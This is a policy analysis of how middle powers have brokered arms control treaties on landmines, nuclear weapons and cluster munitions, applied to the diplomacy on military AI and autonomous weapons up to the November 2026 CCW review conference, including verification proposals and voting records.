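Five countries have left the landmine treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

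Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia, which has never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine. The five cited the "security situation in our region" when leaving the treaty, ABC News reports. The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had argued in March 2025 that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said his country faced no immediate military threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous Russia. Poland and Finland now plan to make millions of anti-personnel mines, according to Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026).

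In March 2025, Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster-munition treaty. Its ministers argued that a small country preparing to defend itself against Russia should not rule out a weapon that Russia uses.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. A withdrawal from the landmine treaty takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war at that point stays bound until the war ends. Ukraine announced in June 2025 that it would withdraw, and military analysts suggested that mines could help slow the Russian advance, according to The Star's *Landmine casualties hit a four-year high* (2025). In July it said instead that it was suspending the treaty. That December the other members concluded that the treaty does not allow suspension, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. Ukraine has kept using mines, and the members cannot make it stop.

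The rule meant to keep members bound during a war has led to an open breach. Without the rule, Ukraine would probably have withdrawn lawfully, leaving the treaty with one fewer member but no precedent for ignoring it. Which outcome is worse for the treaty depends on whether other governments at war copy Ukraine, and so far none has announced a suspension.

Governments that never joined the treaty have given similar reasons for staying out. In a 1997 statement collected by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, Armenia made its membership depend on its neighbours' joining. Azerbaijan said in 2023 that it could not join because of Armenia's military posture. The humanitarian argument for the ban was that mines do too much harm to civilians to be worth using, whatever the enemy does. Most governments accepted this while they felt safe, but five stopped accepting it after a hostile neighbour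 outside the treaty went to war.

Lebanon, by contrast, joined during a conflict on its own territory. The Marshall Islands and Tonga also joined, in 2025, but neither has a hostile neighbour. The five states that left did so legally and with notice, and none appears among the recent users of mines. They might not have bothered to withdraw if they had thought the treaty meaningless.

### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

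In 2017 a similar group of states tried the same method on nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria had held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and the environment. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa then formed the core group that took the proposal through the UN General Assembly. In December 2016 the Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations.

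A conference chaired by Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The Netherlands, the only NATO member that took part, voted against, and Singapore abstained. The treaty bans its members from making, owning, testing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another state station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal by a deadline under international checks.

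No nuclear-armed state attended the negotiations, and none has signed. The United States, Britain and France announced on the day of the vote that they never would, because they thought the treaty incompatible with nuclear deterrence. It came into force in January 2021 and had 74 members and 95 signatories by late 2025. All of the core group had ratified by then except Brazil, which signed on the first day. South Africa was due to preside over the first review conference, scheduled to open in New York on 30 November 2026.

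Members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons gave up less than members of the landmine treaty had, because nearly all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons when they joined the NPT. The new treaty also bans threatening to use nuclear weapons, hosting another state's weapons and helping others do anything it prohibits. These bans would matter most to the allies of nuclear powers, but no NATO state has joined. Sweden, whose diplomats had pressed the superpowers to disarm in the 1960s, voted for the treaty in 2017, declined to sign it in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024.

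Supporters of the treaty argue that it has made nuclear threats harder to justify. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, its members met in Vienna and condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". That November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, the United States and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The wording resembles the Vienna text, but governments also had a more obvious reason to adopt it. Russia had been making such threats all year, and China and India had let Moscow know they disliked them.

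Changes in nuclear arsenals since 2017 do not support the case for the treaty. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the world had about 14,900 nuclear warheads at the start of 2017 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025. The total fell because Russia and the United States dismantled warheads they had already retired. Over the same period, China's stockpile grew from about 270 warheads to about 600, and India and Pakistan added to theirs.

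### What evidence would settle the argument?

The continued non-use of nuclear weapons doesn't show whether the treaty works, because no government had used one in war for more than seventy years before the treaty existed. A better test would be whether a government gave up something it valued and cited the treaty as the reason. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey have long hosted American nuclear weapons. If one of them cited the treaty in asking for their removal while Russia still looked dangerous, that would be strong evidence that the norm had changed. The removal would show very little if the United States had wanted it for its own reasons.

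For landmines and cluster munitions, the most useful comparison is between members and non-members fighting similar wars. Colombia's army kept to the mine ban while its enemies did not, whereas Myanmar's army, outside the treaty, uses mines widely against its opponents. A few such cases cannot rule out that other differences between the two governments explain the contrast, but they are better evidence of a treaty's effect than the many members at peace. Finland and Poland will soon add another case, because after leaving the treaty they will have mines and a reason to want them. If they keep the mines in storage until an invasion, the norm will still have had some influence on them after they left.

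Government records could show what officials privately thought, as the American files on the NPT do. Similar records on the 2023 decision about cluster munitions might show whether officials hesitated because of the treaty, because duds kill children, or because allies objected. These reasons overlap, and a treaty can strengthen the other two even if no official mentions it.

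## Does military AI meet the conditions under which earlier brokers succeeded?

The treaties on nuclear weapons, landmines and cluster munitions suggest five conditions for a middle power to succeed as a broker:

- The rivals already want an agreement and are stuck on a point that a third party can bridge.
- The broker has a seat where delegates write the text.
- Negotiators can define the thing they are limiting.
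- Other states can observe a breach.
- A holdout cannot veto the agreement, or the agreement works without it.

The nuclear test-ban talks show why it matters whether the rivals want a treaty and whether the broker has a seat at the negotiations. In 1962 Washington and Moscow disagreed about compulsory inspections, and the memorandum by the eight non-aligned states only obscured the disagreement. The eight had no seat at the Moscow talks of July 1963 and did not influence the resulting treaty. In 1996 all five recognised nuclear powers wanted a treaty, so the Dutch chairman could resolve the remaining differences with his own text.

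A definition has to close obvious loopholes, which is why Austria deleted "primarily" from the landmine draft. The more a state could gain by cheating, the better other states need to be able to detect it. A complete nuclear test ban needed a worldwide monitoring network, while the landmine treaty operates without inspectors.

Latin America's waivers, the two-thirds rule at Oslo and Australia's decision to take the 1996 test ban to the General Assembly each prevented holdouts from vetoing a treaty. But the test ban's entry-into-force clause gave each of 44 states a veto over whether it took effect.

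Canada and Norway succeeded by leading coalitions of willing states, without the agreement of the United States, Russia or China. For military AI, that approach makes sense only if a ban is worth having without those three countries.

### Would the superpowers have agreed anyway?

For the 1963 test ban, probably yes, because the eight contributed no clause to it.

Without the middle powers, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would still have had its central prohibitions and inspections, but probably not Article VI, on disarmament talks. American officials were still calling such an article non-negotiable when Mexico proposed one. Article V, on peaceful explosions, and Article VII, on regional nuclear-free zones, were also missing from the superpowers' draft of August 1967. Regular review conferences might have survived without Sweden, since other countries wanted them too. The Treaty of Tlatelolco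 and the security guarantee attached to it would not have existed.

Without South Africa, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would probably still have been extended permanently in 1995, but with no statement of principles. Without the Swedish-led experts, the 1996 test ban would have contained the same prohibition, but its monitoring system would probably have been less developed. Australia would have been easier to replace, because another friendly government could have submitted the same text.

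In the CCW, the major powers supported weaker alternatives to the two humanitarian bans, the 1996 mine protocol and the failed 2011 draft on cluster munitions. Smaller states produced the total bans, but these bind only the states that joined.

Smaller states therefore changed what the great powers offered in return for a treaty, or wrote bans that the great powers ignored. They did not get the United States, Russia or China to give up a weapon it still wanted.

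### Military AI against the five conditions

| Condition | Autonomous weapons | Targeting support | Nuclear command and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals want a deal and need a bridge | No | Not yet | Partly |
| Broker has a seat | Yes | Yes, but there is no text | Only if it has nuclear weapons |
| Definable object | Partly | Hardly | Partly |
| Observable breach | Partly, after an attack | Hardly | No |
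| Holdout cannot veto or is not needed | Only outside the CCW, at a price | Partly | No veto, but every rival is needed |

**Autonomous weapons.** The November conference produced no treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both governments agree with the rest of the CCW's expert group that the laws of war apply and that humans stay responsible. The dispute is over whether to write new law. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria and Pakistan think existing law already implies human control and judgment, whereas the United States calls them useful guidance. A mediator can help settle differences in wording, but there is little room for compromise between a treaty and no treaty other than a political declaration.

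A ban on weapons that search an area for targets has become harder to negotiate, because armies would now have to give up something they have. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) argued that a ban could still be preventive because such weapons did not yet exist, apart from possible early models. By September 2026, according to Asia Times, one-way attack drones could already select their own targets.

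Middle powers do take part in the talks, as the Dutch chair's text and the Peruvian draft mandate show. Governments have not resolved the dispute over the definition, and they would also have to decide how to treat defences against incoming missiles, which must fire faster than a person can react. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC 2018) proposes a narrow exception for systems that protect people in this way, but would never let a machine engage human targets. Altmann's proposal would avoid part of the problem by regulating the attack instead of the weapon, requiring an accountable human to control every attack by an uncrewed system.

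A single state can block an agreement in the CCW. Willing states could write a treaty outside it, but that treaty would not bind Russia or the United States.

**Targeting support.** Rival governments have not got far enough in talks on this subject to reach a deadlock. Governments told the UN secretary-general that it needed more dialogue, and they named agreeing on definitions as one of eleven priorities. Deciding which software an agreement covers would be difficult, since the same program may sort photographs, plan supply routes and propose targets. Any government can attend the UN exchanges, and the General Assembly can schedule talks even if a state objects, so a broker has a forum, but nobody has drafted a text to negotiate. An agreement would still have little effect unless the states whose armies use the software joined it. Other states would also struggle to detect a breach, because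 the damage from a strike does not show whether an analyst or a program suggested the target.

The rivals' public positions are closest on nuclear command and control. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) collects promises of human control from the United States, Britain, France and China. China's promise followed a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024, and the American account of the meeting contained the same sentence. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* said Washington had worked for a couple of years to get it, but still would not call it an agreement.

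Lin shows how little such promises rule out. Software could process every signal from satellites and radars and give a president one confident recommendation. A human would still decide, but with nothing else to go on. In November 1979 a training tape got into an American warning computer and caused a false alarm, which Lin thinks an AI given only the sensor data would almost certainly have taken for a real attack. A useful definition would have to name which steps before the decision need a person. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) finds no shared understanding even of "human-in-the-loop" or "human control".

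Of the three candidate brokers, only India has a seat here. No government can veto another's promise, but each will probably be reluctant to accept strict limits that its rivals refuse.

### Why a drone is harder to check than a nuclear test

An underground nuclear explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, while an earthquake, which is a slip along a fault, pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. Both send out waves that cross borders, and distant stations record them without the government's permission. A government can muffle a small blast by setting it off in a large cavern, but it cannot change the recordings other countries make.

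An armed drone with a camera, a radio link and an onboard computer can attack a truck in two ways. It can send video to an operator, who picks out the truck and orders the strike, or it can use its computer to compare shapes in the video with stored images of trucks and attack without anyone's approval. The airframe, camera, warhead and damage to the truck are the same in both cases. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be "just a setting" on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely.

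Inspectors at a drone base could count the drones and measure their bomb bays, but this would not tell them whether a person or software chooses the targets. They could ask to read the software, but Altmann expects armed forces to reject that as far too intrusive. Even a clean inspection would prove little, because the owner could load a different version after the inspectors left.

Evidence from the battlefield can be just as inconclusive. A March 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied it but acknowledged that Turkish systems had the technology.

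The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. That method would not work on software, which emits no neutrons.

### What could governments check instead?

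Altmann and Mark Gubrud suggested in 2013 that inspectors should check attacks afterwards, instead of weapons beforehand. Their method uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one bit of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The scheme has four steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and who was responsible. The weapon separately records when it fired.
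2. Computers at both ends calculate hashes of these recordings and store them with the time. The station sends its hash to the weapon straight after the attack, which shows that the radio link was working.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the army keeps the recordings.
4. Months later, when the recordings would no longer help an enemy, the organisation asks for some of them, chosen at random or because an attack looked suspicious. If anyone has altered a recording, its hash will not match.

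Armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks, so the extra cost would be small. The scheme would detect doctored records, but not an autonomous attack that a government never recorded. For those cases, Altmann suggests looking for outward signs of autonomy, such as reactions too fast for a person or swarms that would need an unrealistic number of operators. He accepts that the method needs testing and that ways of cheating it need study.

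A harder problem is that the scheme needs a working radio link, and armies jam each other's links. The rule would therefore forbid autonomy where commanders most want it, in drones that can finish an attack after losing contact. The recordings would also show that an operator pressed a button, but not that the operator had time to think.

Wreckage can supply more evidence. Kallenborn argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably acted alone, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. The second inference looks weaker, since he also mentions hobbyists who have built autonomous paintball turrets. But military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves. Doctrine, training and equipment purchases can show whether an army plans to use autonomous attacks, but only if its government discloses them or another country's spies discover them.

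For targeting support, test results may be the best that governments can offer each other. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than sixty specialists in Washington that February and recommends special tests for AI in nuclear-related systems, covering reliability, deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and how well people and software work together. Armies could run similar tests on targeting software and publish how often it was wrong and how long a reviewer had for each target without revealing how it worked, though other governments would have to take the figures on trust.

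Limits on AI are hardest to verify in nuclear command systems. Lin calls any agreement to limit AI there "fundamentally unverifiable", because satellites cannot see inside a computer and a state determined to cheat could disguise what its code does. He says the same of military AI in general. Altmann's scheme partly solves the problem for drones, which carry out many attacks and can record each one, but nuclear command systems have no comparable series of launches to audit.

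The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes regular reports on AI use in nuclear operations, independent audits, and automated "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Nuclear-armed governments are unlikely to admit foreign auditors, so the audits would mainly reassure their own citizens.

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns very large AI systems rather than weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) surveys ways to check rules on the development and use of such systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines how the United States and China could check each other, and assumes that a violator might spend billions of dollars on evasion. It mentions autonomous weapons only as another possible subject for an agreement. Methods that look for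 huge computing projects are unlikely to find a targeting program small enough to run on a drone.

### Tran's case for trusted middle states

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that the difficulty of checking AI gives brokers a role. Nobody can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers, and companies and governments have reasons to keep its workings secret. Regulators therefore rely on audits, certificates and disclosure rules, much as medical regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing exactly why the drugs work. In Tran's view, states with technical skill and ties to both the United States and China can certify systems and mediate when the two cannot verify each other's AI.

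Tran describes three ways of doing this. South Korea delayed choosing sides and obtained American waivers for its chip factories in China. Singapore cooperated with each power on selected subjects and wrote AI governance rules that companies adopted. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to shift the discussion of AI towards development and inclusion.

These cases show middle powers protecting their interests and influencing civilian rules, but none shows the United States accepting a third state's certificate as proof of what China was doing, or China accepting one about the United States. South Korea, an American ally, was negotiating for its own companies, and by mid-2025 Washington was considering withdrawing the waivers. Tran also says that the study covers only three cases and offers no full causal theory.

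The comparison with medicines fits weapons less well. A drug company submits its trials because it cannot sell the drug without approval. An army does not need anyone's approval to use its own software, so a certifier would have nothing to withhold.

Even so, one job in military AI fits Tran's argument. Altmann suggests that, before any treaty exists, governments could voluntarily record their attacks and lodge hashes of the recordings with a "trusted intermediary", who would confirm that a recording was genuine. A technically competent middle power could do this without seeing anyone's secrets until the owner chose to release them. But the intermediary would soon face the problem that defeated the eight in 1962. Governments will hold back incriminating recordings if they can choose which ones to release, but many will refuse to take part if they must release whatever the intermediary asks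 for.

### Is nuclear arms control a good model?

Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, take nuclear arms control as their main model for military AI, arguing that the dangers are of similar size and that no other field has such a long record of hostile superpowers reaching verifiable agreements. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, also sees some value in the comparison. He argues that a treaty could stigmatize dangerous uses of AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty stigmatized acquiring the bomb, and that one power could first restrain itself voluntarily and then press the others to do the same.

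Critics say AI and nuclear weapons are too different. Governments developed nuclear weapons and kept control of them, while private companies lead in AI. Bombs need rare materials and large plants, but software is easy to copy. Participants at the Washington meeting doubted that a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would suit AI. Fujimoto and Benz concede much of this and add that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate.

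Fujimoto and Benz also discuss a less encouraging precedent, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. Many governments and companies do biological research, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the work has peaceful uses. Decades of negotiation have not produced a system for checking compliance. They expect military AI to be harder still.

The biological convention is probably a better guide to verification than the nuclear and landmine talks. Those talks remain useful for the diplomacy, because a consensus rule works the same way whatever the weapon. The landmine treaty also shows that states will accept a ban without inspectors when cheating would gain them little. Cheating on a ban on autonomous weapons might gain them more. Altmann expects a machine's faster reactions to matter most between evenly matched armies, and those armies would have the most to fear from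 a rival that cheated.

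## What have middle powers achieved on military AI so far?

Governments have not yet accepted any binding limits on military AI, so they have hardly begun to argue about how to verify compliance. Middle powers have run most of the diplomacy. The Netherlands chaired the expert group on autonomous weapons. Austria, Mexico, the Netherlands and South Korea took resolutions through the UN General Assembly, and the Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits. These efforts have produced an agreed description of an autonomous weapons system, some principles for using one and a mandate for two more years of talks.

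### The Dutch chairman's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, the expert group's Dutch chairman, needed wording that none of the CCW's 128 parties would reject. After governments set out their positions at the first session of 2024, he combined their proposals into one draft, presented it at the second session and kept revising it, so it became known as the rolling text. The group met formally for ten days a year, and he held informal consultations in between, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

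Drafting the text gave him some of the influence that Austria had over the landmine treaty, but he could not call a vote if consensus failed. The expert group's *Rolling text* of December 2025 opens with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a government that had accepted a sentence in 2024 could still reject it on the last afternoon of talks in 2026. The CCW's parties did little to settle anything earlier. Their annual meeting in November 2025 skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

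The draft describes a lethal autonomous weapons system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand, or if it is used to destroy a vehicle without killing anyone. The second condition avoided the dispute over the word "lethal".

The draft has two tiers of rules, prohibitions and restrictions. It prohibits the use of systems that are indiscriminate by nature, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It also prohibits using a system whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited. States would not make or buy systems that cannot comply with the law, apart from a few for training and developing countermeasures.

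Other autonomous weapons would stay legal, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft lists measures that would help to ensure this:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations;
- limits on the types of target, the length and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system can make by itself;
- safeguards to stop the system from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during an operation;
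- a way to switch the system off in time, or a mechanism with which it destroys or disables itself;
- use only within a defined perimeter and against military objects.

The prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. The restrictions could have changed more, by requiring a commander who sent drones to hunt for armoured vehicles to decide beforehand where they could fly, for how long and how many vehicles they could attack. But the draft uses only the word "should" for these measures, which does not create a duty to take them. It also provides for no inspectors and leaves each state to investigate its own incidents.

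### The report of 4 September 2026

Support for turning the draft into a treaty grew quickly in the group's last year. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text rose from over 40 to over 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. By September the total was 76, including 70 parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those 70 were a majority of the CCW's 128 parties, but under the consensus rule a majority was not enough to start negotiations.

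The United States and Russia used the last day to weaken the text. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the talks. In a closed meeting, without UN cameras or campaigners, each government had about ten lawyers working on the text, nearly twice as many people as most other delegations had. Small delegations could not keep up with the changes. The lawyers removed requirements that systems behave predictably and reliably, and that a human review AI-selected targets before an attack.

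According to Human Rights Watch, the final report also dropped the draft's references to the design and development of the weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether people can explain and trace what a system did. It refers only to the laws of war, whereas the draft referred to international law as a whole.

The Americans may have made these changes because the Pentagon was revising its own rules. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has several provisions similar to those the lawyers deleted in Geneva. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September. American diplomats may have been unwilling to promise other countries something their own armed forces were about to drop.

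In den Bosch did manage to protect the definition. According to a United Nations transcript, he recorded in a formal session that evening the group's understanding that a system falls under the definition because of what it can do, regardless of its intended purpose. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. The CCW's 1996 mine rules had taken the opposite approach by using the words "primarily designed".

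He also clarified who has to choose the targets. A weapon may fall outside the definition if officers pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon to attack it. If they specify only a category of target and the weapon selects which objects to attack, it falls within the definition. Without this clarification, a government could have argued that a drone sent to attack "tanks" was only carrying out a choice a person had already made.

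States agreed on the text but disagreed about its purpose. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the report only restated states' existing duties, and that references to human control did not require constant direct control. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Austria told the next meeting that the result was well below its expectations but should become the basis for negotiating a binding instrument. The report recommended only that the review conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the group should continue.

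In den Bosch then stopped the clock, a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group finished in the early hours of 5 September, but the official adoption date is 4 September.

According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, called the report an important step. The praise is partly deserved. The American delegation said the group had long been unable to agree on a definition, and now Russia, the United States, China and India have all accepted the same one. Any later treaty could use it, including one negotiated outside the CCW. But the limits on using the weapons became weaker as the Netherlands got the great powers to accept a description of them.

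### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly votes on disarmament resolutions twice. Its First Committee, where every member state has a seat, votes in October or November, and the full Assembly, or plenary, usually votes in December. The totals differ mostly because some delegations miss one of the votes. Neither vote is legally binding.

Austria has led a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The first asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The second arranged two days of consultations, held in New York in May 2025. The third urged the expert group to finish its elements with a view to future negotiations. The table shows the votes for and against each resolution, and the abstentions.

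| Year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

The United States voted for the resolution in 2023 and 2024, under President Biden, and against it in 2025, under President Trump. Israel also began voting against it that year, and the two countries joined Russia, Belarus and North Korea in opposition. India voted against it in 2023 and has abstained since. Support still grew after the American reversal, and the resolution received 163 votes in committee in October 2026, seven more than the year before.

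Support for a treaty is smaller than the large majorities suggest, because a government can vote for more discussion in New York without accepting any limits on its own weapons. In 2026, 163 governments voted for Austria's resolution. Three weeks later, Stop Killer Robots listed 98 governments as favouring a binding instrument, so at least 65 of those that voted for the resolution were not on the list.

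The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate resolution on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2 in 2024 and by 167 to 5 in 2025. It has asked governments to do little more than submit their views and attend meetings, which probably explains the wide margins.

In 2025, Mexico and its partners chose a more sensitive subject, the use of AI in nuclear command and control. Their resolution passed the plenary by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It had nearly fifty fewer supporters than the Dutch–Korean text. Many governments that were willing to discuss military AI in general were evidently reluctant to tell nuclear-armed states, some of them allies, how to run their nuclear forces.

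### The June 2026 exchange

The 2025 Dutch–Korean resolution led to the informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. The format resembled Austria's consultations of May 2025, and delegates had no authority to adopt a text.

More than sixty UN members have never joined the CCW, and its expert group deals only with autonomous weapons. Targeting-support software therefore had no regular diplomatic forum until Dutch and South Korean diplomats created one. But the talks there did not commit any government to a rule, or even to a shared definition of the software.

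### Three summits and fewer signatures

The summits on responsible military AI bring together ministers, officers, companies and researchers. The hosts choose the format, so no government can block the final document, and those that dislike it do not sign.

| Summit | Document | Governments that signed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
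| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

Russia signed none of the summit documents, which are not legally binding. The first was very general. The Seoul blueprint went further on human control and risk assessment, and China, which had signed the first document, did not sign it. By the Spanish summit in A Coruña, the United States had stopped signing too. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries remain unrestricted.

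The number of governments signing summit declarations has fallen, while support for Austria's resolution has held up. The summits are probably the better guide to what governments are willing to do, because a government that signs a declaration at least faces embarrassment if its armed forces ignore it, whereas voting for a resolution mostly commits it to more meetings. Still, the 2023 summit in The Hague remains the only time a middle power has got both Washington and Beijing to sign a document on military AI in general.

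### The review conference opens without an agenda

The CCW holds a review conference about every five years. The seventh was due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and delegations had three plans for what should follow the expert group's report:

- Austria, Brazil and the five other states that had asked for negotiations in October wanted a binding protocol within a year.
- Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed to negotiate a protocol over two years.
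- The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

Schialer tried to mediate with a plan that kept the protocol the seven wanted and gave the reluctant governments twice as long to negotiate it. The United States accepted neither the protocol nor the deadline in its own plan, so the extra year did not address its objection.

Russia started a procedural dispute before delegates reached any of this. Two smaller CCW meetings the previous week, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, had ended without adopting their agendas. According to Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), the European Union attends CCW meetings as an observer and often uses its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", with the whole segment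 stopping if any party complained of a breach. Ireland called this "a prospective veto", and the United States and Britain also objected.

On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda of the review conference, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, could not overrule it. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), a summary of reporting by Politico and NPR, says that delegates got round the veto by meeting informally. This shut out observers. Campaigners, who had been able to question governments directly in Dublin in 2008, had to wait in the corridors in Geneva.

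### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

In the first half of the week, a clear majority backed Schialer's plan, and about a dozen states supported the faster one. The wording then got weaker at almost every stage. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold's newsletter is published by Lex International, which advocates for a treaty, but the news agencies' reports agree with this account on the main points.

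| Time | What delegates had in front of them |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | A mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same mandate in square brackets, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
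| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", and no prohibitions or restrictions |
| Saturday, 4:30 | Negotiators announce the deal |

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Schialer's text were in square brackets, which mark words that at least one delegation has not accepted. Delegates had also added a sentence under which the protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, which means writing down rules that already apply, and would develop new ones only "where necessary". This change was at least as important as the later quarrel over the verb. Governments that want a treaty do so because they think existing law has gaps, and a text that only codified that law would leave them open.

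Friday afternoon's "framework protocol" puzzled almost everyone because the CCW is already a framework treaty, and nobody could explain what a framework protocol within it would be.

On Friday evening the talks ran past their deadline, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had resisted binding rules, as had the United States. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany suggested an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Switzerland had said in September that it was also open to a mixture. So the compromise on an instrument of uncertain status had European support and was only partly a concession to Moscow and Washington.

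South Korea shows how much a middle power's behavior can vary by subject. It co-founded the summits and co-leads a UN resolution on military AI, but it faces North Korea across a fortified border and did not want a treaty limiting autonomous weapons.

By 2 a.m. on Saturday the pro-treaty majority had given up the commitment to a binding protocol. It had kept the verb "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which referred to the two tiers of the rolling text. Russia reportedly objected to both. Delegates heard in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. If that is true, no other rewording could have won Russia over, and the majority gained nothing from its earlier concessions.

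Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico. Without a new mandate, the expert group would have had no work after 2026. When Norway faced a similarly weak offer on cluster munitions in 2006, it announced its own conference, but none of the seven sponsors had a rival process ready to announce in 2026. Russia and the United States could accept having no agreement, so the majority had little to threaten them with.

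### The mandate to 2028 and its critics

Under the decision of 21 November, the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 trying to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under the laws of war. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to JURIST. Both steps will need the consent of Russia and the United States.

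Thöni and the Swiss foreign ministry called the agreement a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion, and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". ABC News reports that she also acknowledged people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding deal by the end of 2026. Negotiators told NPR, in *Killer robots* (2026), that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament diplomacy could still work.

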